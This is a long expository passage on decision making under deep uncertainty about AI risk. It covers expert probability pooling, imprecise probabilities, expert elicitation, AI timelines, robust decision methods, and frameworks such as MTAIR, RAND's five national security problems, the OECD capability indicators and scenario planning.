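Averaging can create beliefs that no expert holds. Suppose two engineers agree that two safeguards fail independently, but one gives each safeguard a 1/3 chance of failing and the other gives 2/3. Their average for each safeguard is 1/2, so the chance that both fail should be 1/4 if the failures are independent. But the engineers' figures for a double failure are 1/9 and 4/9, which average to 5/18. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the averaged probabilities imply that the failures are linked, although both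 engineers believe they are independent.

Unequal weights don't remove the difficulty. The precaution is worth taking if the worried expert has more than about 20% of the weight in the linear pool, but the threshold rises to about 68% in the logarithmic pool. A third approach, the most faithful to Bayesian principles, is for the minister to treat both opinions as evidence and update their own prior. The minister then has to judge how reliable each expert is and how far the two rely on the same information, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about those judgments too.

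Pooling is harder still when people also differ over values. Suppose two governments are deciding whether to race to build a powerful AI system. Each gives itself an 80% chance of winning, values a win at 5 and values a defeat at −10, so each expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 from racing. If an adviser averages their probabilities and their values, each side has a 50% chance and a win for either side is worth −2.5, so the adviser rejects a race that both governments want. The adviser may well be right, since the governments can't both have an 80% chance. But theorists have proved more generally that when people differ in both probabilities and values, no compromise between them is guaranteed to respect every preference they share.

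### No reference class, theory or track record

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can put probabilities on unique events. But in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody has justified the probabilities given for an AI catastrophe well enough for a government to act on them. Companies and researchers may use such forecasts as they like, but a government that stops people from releasing AI models openly has to give them a reason. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

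A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar cases, as insurers do. For AI, people have tried comparisons to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. According to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend based on deaths that AI has already caused would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe today's technology and not the future systems that people fear.

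Another way to justify a probability is to derive it from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids. They can estimate how often large impacts happen from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture everywhere. The closest equivalent for AI is to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this estimate far weaker than those used for asteroids, and the estimate doesn't address loss of control.

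Without cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer judgment, and judgments vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts gave probabilities of AI extinction from 0.25% to 12%, a nearly fiftyfold range. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records are little help in deciding whom to believe, because they are weak evidence of skill with rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who knows the true probability of every event, and another, G, who also knows but never gives a probability below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. G's forecasts are wrong on only one question in a hundred, and even then the error lowers G's score very little. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that F would outscore G under the logarithmic rule.

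That figure depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events. If the forecaster is right, about five should happen, and there is only a 0.7% chance that none will. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. So a few hundred questions about rare events could expose a large exaggeration. But nobody has a few hundred settled questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for AI, even though their example makes the problem look more hopeless than it generally is.

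Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also pushes the numbers up, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says zero and is wrong, and it rewards people for reporting the mean of an uncertain belief. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk is 0.1% and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20% should report about 2.1%, which is about twenty times the figure they think is probably right. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a distortion. A Bayesian would say that 2.1% is the number the minister needs, because it takes into account the 10% chance that the risk is much larger.

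Numbers do not always make a debate clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she gave an AI catastrophe only a 15% chance. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist if their estimate were about a thousandth of that. They think experts turn vague fears into precise figures, and policymakers then turn those figures back into vague fears.

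One reader of their essay objected that uncertainty weakens the case against restricting AI as well as the case for it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but that forecast has no reference class either. They answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof. This is a political principle, and people who think a government is as responsible for the harms it fails to prevent as for those it causes will reject it. The principle also gives no guidance on precautions that restrict nobody, such as paying for research.

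Another reader raised a problem that seems more serious for the Bayesian. A minister who knows the probability of catastrophe still doesn't know how much a policy would change it. There is a clear estimate of the danger from asteroids if nobody acts, but not of the danger from AI, because companies make their systems controllable partly in order to sell them. The minister's decision depends as much on the assumption that the precaution halves the risk as on the risk itself. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even the direction of a policy's effect can be uncertain. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and let one flaw spread everywhere. If the minister thinks the precaution is as likely to raise the risk by half as to halve it, the expected saving is zero and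 the precaution isn't worth buying at any value of *p*.

### Belief as a range of probabilities

The classic case for using more than one probability comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who published it in 1961. An urn contains 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble and offers these bets:

| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
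|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 1/3 |
| II | Blue | Between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III, because they like to know the odds. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. To explain preferring I to II, a person would have to think red is more likely than blue. Bets III and IV both win on yellow, so to explain preferring IV to III, the person would have to think blue is more likely than red.

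A Bayesian can call this pattern a mistake or attribute it to suspicion that whoever offers the bet has rigged it. Some experiments have found the pattern less common than once thought. Supporters of imprecise probability think the choices are reasonable. They represent the person's beliefs by the set of all probability distributions that fit what the person knows, which put red at one-third and blue anywhere from zero to two-thirds. Someone who judges each bet by its worst expected result will then prefer I to II (1/3 against 0) and IV to III (2/3 against 1/3).

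The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee in which each member assigns one probability to each event. A set can distinguish evidence that a coin is fair from ignorance of its bias, which a single probability can't. A Bayesian would give heads 50% for a coin that has come up heads in half of a hundred tosses and, with no other information, 50% for a coin of unknown bias. With a set, the first belief is 50% and the second is the whole range from 0 to 100%. A set can also represent the opinions of a real group whose members disagree.

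The members of the minister's committee hold every probability from 0.1% to 20%, so their estimates of the precaution's expected saving run from 0.05 to 10 units. They would all buy it at a cost below 0.05 and all reject it at a cost above 10. At the actual cost of 2, members above 4% say yes and members below 4% say no. This leaves the minister with an incomplete ranking of the options, which differs from a tie. If the minister were indifferent, a small discount would settle the matter, but cutting the cost to 1.9 only moves the dividing line to 3.8% and leaves the committee split.

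The minister still has to act, and the set of estimates alone doesn't determine how. Judging each option by its worst expected result favours the precaution, because at 20% the expected loss is 12 units with it and 20 without. But that rule uses only the most worried expert's estimate, so if another expert joined and said 90%, that number would determine the decision. Other rules, such as limiting how far a choice can fall short of the best available one, use more of the range. The choice of rule and of which experts to include now matters as much as the pooling method did before.

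New evidence can narrow or widen the set. Every member applies Bayes's rule separately.

| Evidence | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Verdict at a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 20% | Split |
| Ten times likelier if the catastrophe is coming | 1% | 71% | Split |
| Ten times likelier if it isn't | 0.01% | 2.4% | All reject |

Alarming evidence widens the range of the members' estimates from about 20 percentage points to about 70 and leaves them divided on the policy, while reassuring evidence of the same strength brings them to agreement on it. Reassuring evidence with a likelihood ratio of just over 6 would be enough to bring every member below 4%, but alarming evidence would need a ratio of about 42 to bring them all above it. From these ratios, the minister can see how much evidence would produce agreement on the policy, even if the members never agree on the risk.

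In some cases the range widens whatever people learn, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a friend takes a fair coin and a claim you know nothing about. The friend hides the coin's markings and writes the claim on one side and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Before the toss, everyone on your committee gives heads 50%. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it's false. A member who gives the claim 90% now gives heads 90%, and one who gives it 10% gives heads 10%. The committee's probabilities for heads were all 50% and now range from 0 to 100%, and the same would have happened if the denial had landed face up.

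Critics think dilation shows that something is wrong with sets of probabilities, since people should not expect information to make them less sure whatever it turns out to be. Defenders reply that each probability in the set has been updated correctly, and that a real group with different views about the claim would split in the same way. Participants in the adversarial collaboration similarly drew opposite conclusions about AI risk from the same imagined economic boom. However, people who use a single probability can expect that free information won't make their decisions worse on average, and this guarantee is weaker for people who use a set.

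A very wide set of probabilities can also prevent learning. If the committee's estimates range from 0 to 100%, ordinary evidence will not narrow that range, because members who start at 0 or 100% never change their estimates. Complete open-mindedness is therefore useless in practice, and someone has to exclude the most extreme views.

The philosopher Adam Elga raised another difficulty about choices made one at a time. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias. One bet wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads, and a second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a profit of 5, but a committee that considers each bet separately may be split on both and refuse them. A government could make the same mistake with two programmes, one that helps if AI advances quickly and another that helps if it advances slowly. Some decision rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets,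 though they give odd results in other cases, and some philosophers think refusing both is permissible. For a government, the simplest remedy is to judge the two programmes together.

### When to ask experts for numbers

Even people who doubt pooled probabilities may want to know what experts think. Expert elicitation uses structured interviews to draw out experts' careful judgments, usually as probability distributions. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), Morgan treats it as a supplement to research, not a cheap substitute, and says analysts should use it only when the best research will still leave too much unknown by the time someone has to decide.

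Morgan's first condition is that some people must be able to predict the thing in question, which takes more than knowing a lot about the subject. Morgan becomes more doubtful as questions move from matters of fact and well-tested models to outcomes that depend on how individuals and societies behave.

The interviewer also has to work against overconfidence. In 21 studies with more than 10,000 questions, people's ranges were consistently too narrow. Physicists have the same problem. For over two decades, the recommended range for the speed of light left out the value scientists now accept. Morgan therefore asks about extremes first and the best estimate last, so that people don't cling to their first number. In one illustration, a colleague says the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes at most. When asked whether it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers a 60-minute drive and a missed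 flight, and raises the maximum to 65.

Morgan chooses experts to cover every major school of thought, not to represent the profession in proportion, and generally prefers to show their answers side by side. If experts have different models of how something works, a combined distribution may match no expert's view. With the answers shown separately, the minister would see both 0.1% and 20%, and the reasoning behind each.

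Others combine answers, but only after testing the experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the Classical Model, which gives more weight to experts who did well on questions whose answers the analysts already knew. Officials relied on it during the volcanic eruption on Montserrat that began in 1995, and researchers have checked its performance on 33 professional studies. The method needs test questions that require the same skill as the question being studied. Nobody has found such questions for an AI catastrophe, since short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views about the long run.

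By these standards, elicitation is easiest to defend for questions such as what next year's AI systems will cost to run or how they will score on a realistic test of office work. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of meaningful milestones like these. They cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "parity" with human intelligence before 2040. They agree with the number, but only because the question defines parity by exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Extinction by 2100 depends heavily on what governments and companies do, so it fails or nearly fails Morgan's first condition. Interviewing experts about it can still show a government which models they are using, but it can't supply a reliable value of *p*.

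### Planning for early and late dates

The date of powerful AI is somewhere between those cases. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing between early and late ones. His dates are for transformative AI, which is roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that such AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

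One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree. To be confident in a narrow range of dates, you would have to think it very unlikely that any of those who disagree with you sees the matter more clearly. He also points out that the forecasters are unsure. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. He gave 28% to the current US presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to later ones. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would be ignoring nearly two-thirds of the probability in Kokotajlo's forecast.

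Ord suggests that a simple mixture of three forecasters' distributions would be a reasonable guide. This is the linear pool again, and its advantage here is that it keeps any date that at least one forecaster takes seriously, whereas a geometric mean nearly eliminates any date that one of them almost rules out.

A minister who is unsure when AI will arrive should not just pick a favourite date from the range. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear, because it may last until the AI arrives. They should prepare for early dates without abandoning work that takes years to produce results. If AI arrives in 2035, different companies may build it and different governments may be in power, so plans that depend on today's leaders could be useless by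 then.

Ord gives the example of a book that needs five years to have any influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. Even a wide distribution over arrival dates gives a single probability for those five years, and the calculation relies on that number. Someone who would accept any figure from 10% to 50% could say only that the book keeps between 50% and 90% of its value. That range may be enough to choose a project, because a person's best project is often several times as good as the next best.

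Some people who work on AI safety accept that AI could arrive at a wide range of dates but still want most effort to go towards preparing for the early ones. They argue that an early arrival would be more dangerous, that fewer people are working on the problem now, and that it is easier to plan for a world like today's. They also expect work aimed at early dates to remain useful if AI comes late, while a slow project is worth nothing if AI arrives before it is finished.

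Their argument depends on how much more an action achieves in the early case. Suppose a slow project does 1 unit of good if AI takes more than five years and none otherwise, while a quick project does *L* units of good if AI arrives within five years. With Ord's 20%, the quick project is better when

0.2 × L > 0.8 × 1

so *L* must be more than 4. If the quick project would also do half a unit of good in the late case, *L* only has to be more than 2. For someone who gives early arrival 50%, any *L* above 1 is enough even if the quick project is useless later. Two people can therefore agree on the dates and still choose different projects because they disagree about *L*, for which there is even less evidence. It could also be low, if five years is too short for anyone to change much.

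Ord accepts that work done now may count for more because so few people are doing it. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time once they account for the chance that AI arrives early. His main example of slow growth is Giving What We Can, a charity pledge he helped start in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have since joined. Individuals have to choose between quick and slow projects, but a government or a large funder can pay for both. Ord thinks the world as a whole does too little to prepare for AI arriving early, and that people who already work on AI safety may be doing too little to prepare for it arriving late.

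## What a shared framework would have to provide

People who want a shared framework for AI might mean a common forecast, a common vocabulary or a common procedure for reaching decisions. A group can have one of these without the others. The two sides in a lawsuit, for example, disagree about what happened and want opposite results, but they use the same legal terms and accept the same rules for reaching a verdict.

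### Forecast, vocabulary or procedure

A common forecast would be the most convenient for a government, which could use it directly in an expected-value calculation. It is also the hardest to get, since months of structured argument barely moved people's estimates of how likely catastrophe is. A forecast that everyone accepts can still be wrong. The AI 2027 team shared a forecast about scientific discovery with Narayanan and Kapoor, and it was probably wrong.

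With a common vocabulary, people would agree on what counts as AGI, adoption or loss of control, and perhaps on what the evidence so far shows, while still expecting different futures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which grew out of a 2023 summit of world leaders, has roughly this aim, stated as a "shared understanding" of what AI can do, the risks and the available remedies. A common vocabulary makes it easier to see where people disagree, but a minister would need more than that to decide what to do about the disagreement.

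A common procedure would settle how to compare policies and how to choose when the parties still disagree. People could then accept the same policy for different reasons, as the two sides did when both endorsed independent audits. The methods of decision making under deep uncertainty mainly offer this kind of framework.

### Agreeing on decisions

In the World Bank working paper *Agreeing on Robust Decisions*, Kalra, Hallegatte and colleagues (2014) call the usual approach "agree on assumptions". Analysts first settle what the future will be like, or how likely each possible future is, and then work out which policy is best. One of their examples is a $20 billion system to protect New Orleans from category 5 hurricanes, the strongest kind. If such a storm has a 1-in-500 chance of striking each year and would do $25 billion of damage, the expected loss is $50 million a year. The value of preventing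 that loss over the system's lifetime depends on the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit counts than a present one.

| Assumptions | Benefit at a 7% discount rate | Benefit at a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of a storm stays the same | $1.3 billion | $6 billion |
| The chance rises fivefold over the century | $2.4 billion | $23 billion |
| The chance rises fivefold and a flood costs at least $60 billion | $4.8 billion | $46 billion |

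The system is worth its cost in only two of the six cases. People who know this have a reason to argue for assumptions that favour the policy they already want. Kalra and colleagues warn that the process can then end in deadlock.

Kalra and colleagues propose reversing the order, an approach they call "agree on decisions". Analysts test each policy under everyone's assumptions and look for the conditions in which it fails. The parties then discuss those conditions. In the table, someone who insists on a 7% discount rate would reject the system whatever happens to the climate, so more research on hurricanes wouldn't change their mind. For someone who prefers 3%, the choice depends on how often storms occur in the future.

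In a second example, a local government has to choose a plan for managing a forest and the floods downstream. Four experts expect different combinations of rainfall and timber demand. Kalra and colleagues score three plans in each expert's future and calculate each plan's regret, which is how far it scores below the best plan in that future. Plan 1 is best if the future resembles the past. If rainfall and timber demand both rise, it scores −2 and the best plan scores 3, so its regret is 5. Plans 2 and 3 never have a regret above 1, so the experts can reject Plan 1 without agreeing on which future to expect.

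The same process can use several measures of success at once. For instance, the parties can count lives saved separately from money, so they don't have to agree on the price of a life before they start.

Reversing the order postpones some disputes about probability but doesn't remove them all. Once the parties know which conditions make a policy fail, they still have to judge whether those conditions are likely enough to matter. Kalra and colleagues separate Plan 2 from Plan 3 partly by average regret, which treats the four futures as equally likely. But the remaining question is often easier. The minister in the earlier example only had to decide whether the chance of a loss was above or below 4%.

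The forest example also assumes that someone can score each plan in each future. With AI, people who agree about the future may disagree about what a policy would do in it. For example, an audit law might make a dangerous system less likely, or it might give officials false confidence.

### Many models and repeated discussion

Lempert addresses this problem with what he calls model pluralism, which means using several models instead of one. In his 2025 paper, he argues that under deep uncertainty, advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions.

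In the presentation *A New Decision Science for Complex Systems*, Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2015) distinguish two ways of using a model. A consolidative model gathers everything known about a system and, once validated, can serve as a substitute for the real world. An exploratory model lets analysts see what follows from each set of assumptions without favouring any of them. Analysts could test an AI policy in one model where AI research speeds itself up and another where slow adoption by firms limits the effects. If the policy works acceptably in both, the parties don't have to decide which model is right.

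The other half of Lempert's proposal is "deliberation with analysis". The people involved in a decision define their goals and options, and analysts test the options. The participants then discuss the results and revise their options, and sometimes their goals, for another round of tests. This process helps produce the definition of the problem, which conventional analysis requires before the work begins. The participants make the final choice themselves.

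Lempert (2025), in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?*, says experts should stop asking what will happen and help find policies that bring good results whatever happens. Such policies may not exist for AI. A policy that suits a world where progress has stalled may fail in a world with superintelligence, and the analysis might only show that no policy does well in both. Lempert helped develop the methods for finding such policies, and much of the experience with them comes from problems such as water management, where people have better models than they do for AI.

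### Eight requirements

The reasons people still disagree about AI suggest what a framework would need:

- Fixed definitions, because some disputes about AGI are only about the word.
- Facts, causal models and values kept apart, because a measurement can settle a dispute about facts but not one about what matters.
- Room for rival models, because much of the disagreement is about what capable AI would do, and neither side will give up its model just to join the discussion.
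- A link from each uncertainty to a choice, because most of the disputes will outlast the decisions, and governments need to know which of them would change a policy.
- Observable tests agreed in advance, because each side has been able to explain almost any result afterwards.
- A place for extreme outcomes, because the case for worrying about AI depends on them and a single "most likely" future leaves them out.
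- Speed, because AI has sometimes passed a milestone years before the median expert expected it to.
- Acceptance by all camps, because people learn most readily from those they already trust.

It will be hard to meet all of these requirements at once. Lempert and colleagues describe a Colorado River study that included dozens of workshops over two years so that seven states and many other water users could take part. The workshops probably helped the study win acceptance, but an AI model that was new at the first workshop would be out of date by the last. A quick exercise with a few experts would be more current but probably less widely accepted.

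Nobody has built a framework for AI that meets the whole list. Three projects have attempted parts of it.

### A map of the arguments

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) aimed to map the main hypotheses and cruxes in debates about catastrophic risk from AI. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map connects beliefs about analogies, hardware and self-improvement to one another, to the value of different kinds of safety research, and to the ways AI might cause a catastrophe.

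An arrow from one hypothesis to another means that learning about the first should change the probability of the second. For example, whether advanced AI will pursue goals as an agent affects how likely it is to modify itself or design successors. That affects how fast its abilities might grow, which affects the chance of a catastrophe. The software can combine experts' probabilities for each step, and users can substitute their own.

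A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this is useful. Suppose there is only one route to catastrophe, with four steps. The probability of each step assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Worried researcher | Sceptic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursues goals as an agent | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| It can design better successors | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Its abilities then grow very fast | 50% | 10% | 5 |
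| People lose control | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| All four | 18% | 1% | 18 |

The two final estimates differ by a factor of 18, and the largest part of that difference comes from the speed of growth. These two people would do better to discuss that speed than whether AI will be an agent. The MTAIR map also includes the analogies and general priors that seem to lie behind much of the real disagreement, and possibilities such as slower improvement and advanced AI that isn't an agent.

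A map of this kind works less well for people who reject its structure. Narayanan and Kapoor think that controls outside an AI system can keep it safe, so they might want to add steps to it before assigning any probabilities. The map's outcomes are catastrophes, so it is less useful to someone weighing AI's benefits against its risks. Many of its hypotheses also lack a date or an observation that would settle them.

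The work is also slow. In the preface to the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) describes the MTAIR team's approach as "arduously manual". The thesis presents a system that uses AI to extract models of this kind from written arguments. Automation could keep a map up to date, but the people whose arguments it represents would still have to check its accuracy.

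### Five problems for a defence strategy

RAND's list of five problems starts from a decision that a government has to make. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a US Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a February paper with Joel Predd. AGI might:

- give one country a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that leaves an enemy unable to strike back
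- shift the balance of power towards the countries that adopt it best
- help people without expertise to build dangerous weapons
- act as an independent force that people can't control
- cause instability as countries race to build it, even if they have misjudged what it can do

Mitre proposed the list as a rubric for judging the US National Defense Strategy. An official can ask how a strategy would deal with each problem without first deciding when AGI will arrive or which problem is most likely. The list also includes problems relevant to both worldviews. The wonder weapon would worry someone who expects sudden leaps in the laboratory. The shift in power depends on adoption, and Mitre cites historical evidence that adopting a military technology well has mattered more than inventing it.

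The rubric also helps find conflicts between goals. Mitre has warned that progress on one problem could make another worse, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). A crash programme to build AGI first, for instance, might protect a country from a rival's wonder weapon but intensify the race.

But an official can't determine from a list of problems how much of one to accept in order to reduce another, or what evidence should change the strategy. The list also reflects the point of view of US national security. A Chinese planner could use the same five headings and reach opposite conclusions, and a labour minister would find little about jobs.

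### A scale for what AI can do

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has concentrated on measurement. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) compares AI with human abilities on nine scales, including language, problem solving, creativity and the handling of objects. More than 50 experts worked on the scales over five years. Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, where AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability.

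The OECD rated AI at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales as of November 2024. It used tests for some abilities and expert judgment for others, especially at the higher levels. The ratings describe the best system in each field, so no single system necessarily reaches all of them. Creativity was rated at level 3 because of the game-playing program AlphaZero, although the typical language model was at level 2.

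These scales separate measurement from values better than the other two projects do, because the OECD lets users decide what AI should be allowed to do. *The OECD AI exposure measure* links AI's ratings to policy by comparing them with the abilities each occupation requires. A small gap means AI is close to having the necessary abilities, but whether people in that occupation lose their jobs still depends on adoption, regulation and how firms reorganise.

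The OECD's scales have some inconsistencies. Language models sometimes state false information as fact, and one scale puts solving this problem at level 5, while another puts the ability to evaluate one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD acknowledges that it may have to reconcile the scales and that many researchers may disagree with its ratings.

Keeping the ratings up to date with AI is a more serious difficulty. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026. That February, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) still used the late-2024 ratings as the baseline for a set of OECD scenarios. Those ratings predate AI's recent results in mathematics, so a government relying on them would underestimate what AI can do.

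This table gives a rough judgment of the three projects.

| Requirement | MTAIR | Five problems | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definitions | Mostly | Loose | Mostly |
| Facts, models and values apart | Partly | No | Yes |
| Room for rival models | Yes, within one structure | Yes | Has no model of AI's effects |
| Link to choices | Partly | Yes, for defence | Partly, for jobs and education |
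| Tests agreed in advance | No | No | Partly |
| Extreme outcomes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Speed | No | Needs little updating | Not so far |
| Acceptance by all camps | Unproven | Unlikely outside the US | Unproven |

The three projects could complement one another, with the OECD measuring abilities, a map like MTAIR's tracing their consequences, and a rubric like RAND's connecting those consequences to a strategy. But their parts don't currently fit together. For example, a crucial question in the MTAIR map is whether AI can improve AI, and none of the OECD's nine scales measures that directly. The most important gap may be that none of the projects has got opposing camps to agree beforehand on which observations would change a policy.

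### Whether a young field needs rivals

Some might object that it is too early for a common framework. Nobody knows which concepts will matter most in ten years, and researchers who all use the same concepts may stop looking for better ones. The mistaken joint forecast about scientific discovery shows that opponents can make the same mistake.

This objection is strong against a shared forecast but much weaker against a shared procedure of the kind Lempert describes, which needs rival models to test policies against. If everyone adopted the same model, the tests would reveal less.

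Fixed definitions are harder to defend, because a poor one can misdirect research for years. A reasonable compromise is to add new definitions when people need them but judge existing predictions by the definitions they relied on, so that forecasters can't escape a bad prediction by changing what it meant.

Rivalry also has drawbacks. Meyer argues that technical, policy and strategic researchers use incompatible frameworks, and that this has left work on AI safety fragmented despite billions in funding. Meyer was proposing a tool to solve that problem, so the assessment isn't neutral. But the problem is easy to see in the dispute over doctors' use of AI, where each side could cite a survey that measured something different.

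### Whether the designer decides the result

The designers of a framework could also settle the dispute in advance through the choices they make. Kalra and colleagues criticize cost-benefit analysis on these grounds, because analysts' choices of what to count may reflect their own priorities and not those of the people affected. The same criticism applies to Kalra and colleagues' own method, because someone has to choose which policies, measures of success and futures to consider.

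Suppose a government is comparing a cautious AI policy with a permissive one. The cautious policy has a regret of 0 if AI advances quickly and 3 if it advances slowly. The permissive policy has a regret of 4 if AI advances quickly and 0 if it advances slowly.

| Futures in the test | Average regret, cautious | Average regret, permissive |
|---|---|---|
| One fast, one slow | 1.5 | 2 |
| One fast, two slow | 2 | 1.3 |

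Adding a second slow future reverses the result, even if it differs from the first only in details that don't affect the regret. Judging each policy by its greatest regret avoids this, because the figures stay at 3 and 4 no matter how many copies we add. But a single new future in which caution causes a regret of 5, perhaps by delaying an important medicine, would then make the permissive policy look better.

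*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which applies robust decision making to extreme AI risks, selects scenarios for variety instead of likelihood and warns that adding scenarios without curating them could introduce bias. Its four classes of scenario are concentration of power, loss of control, biological threats that involve AI, and cyber threats that involve AI. These are sensible choices for crisis planning, but a government that used only these scenarios to decide whether to restrict AI in general would see the dangers of acting too little and hardly any of the downsides of acting too much.

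Definitions can have a similar effect. The OECD suggests level 5 on all nine of its scales as a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence. Two of the scales measure object handling and robot intelligence, so AI that could take over AI research but not tidy a kitchen would fall short, although the AI 2027 team would consider it the most important development of all.

Even a careful analysis can look partisan to people whose position it doesn't support. In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal terrorism insurance programme, RAND tested the programme under many assumptions. More than a dozen parts of its model were uncertain, and RAND found that the most important were the probability of a large attack and how much the government would compensate people without insurance. Lempert and colleagues report that a supporter cited the study in the Senate and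 that opponents called it "insidious". Lempert and colleagues think the study usefully informed the debate, but it clearly didn't persuade everyone that the method was neutral.

One way to limit the designer's power is to let each camp supply its own futures and measures of success, and to publish the model so that others can change it. Another is to run a separate analysis for each worldview and look for agreement only on policies. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), commenting on a proposal of this kind by Lempert and a colleague in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, suggests that separate analyses let people stay loyal to communities that share their values, which may be necessary before they can compromise.

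Someone still has to decide which camps to invite and what happens if they find no policy that all of them accept. A rule that the government then does nothing favours those who oppose restrictions, while a rule that it takes precautions favours those who fear a catastrophe. The parties would have to settle this before they saw the results, and modelling can't settle it for them because it is a choice between political principles.

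## Scenario methods: how sets of AI futures are built and used

A scenario set is a small group of contrasting futures, often three to five, that planners use to test how a plan would fare in each. A forecast gives the probability of an event, whereas most scenario sets leave probability out. A detailed narrative such as AI 2027 follows a single course of events, while a set covers several. People can use a set without believing that any of its futures will happen, as long as they accept that each could.

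*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) traces the method to American and French government agencies in the 1950s. The oil company Shell adopted it in the late 1960s, and other companies noticed when Shell coped well with the 1973 oil crisis. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using scenarios.

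### From two axes to hundreds of combinations

The simplest way to build a set of scenarios uses two axes. As a University of Liverpool briefing describes it, planners first list the political, economic, social and technical forces that might shape the future. They rate each for impact and uncertainty, choose two that are high on both, and draw them as the axes of a grid. They then write a story for each of the four quadrants. The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used a version of this method to explore how British society might change by 2050, and added a model of the energy system to each story.

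For AI, the axes might be the speed of progress and the number of developers at the frontier. Fast progress with one leading developer would give a single company or state enormous power, while fast progress with many could produce a race. But this grid leaves out whether firms adopt AI and whether the systems do what their developers intend, and either could change the outcome in all four quadrants.

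Morphological analysis can handle more uncertainties. Analysts give each uncertainty a few possible values and consider every combination. With two values each, *n* uncertainties have 2ⁿ combinations, which is 4 for two uncertainties, 32 for five and 512 for nine. Since 512 is too many to write useful stories about, the analysts look for pairs of values that can't occur together. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the combinations. Nine uncertainties form 36 pairs, each with four possible pairs of values, so 144 quick checks can replace much of the work of judging 512 complete futures.

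The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, built its scenarios this way and published them in July 2025 as *The future of AI*. Its researchers listed 25 factors and kept nine that mattered to decisions and were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster. They ruled out any future in which the US and China have an AI arms race but AI can't speed up research that much, because they thought the two governments would have too little reason to race. That rule alone removes 128 of the 512 possible combinations of answers.

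Some contradictions appear only when analysts look at three values together. For example, CFG assumed that if one developer is a year ahead of all its competitors and the US is less than a year ahead of China, there must also be an international agreement, presumably because the leading developer might then be an international project. The researchers sorted the remaining combinations into about ten narratives, which they revised after comments from 20 experts.

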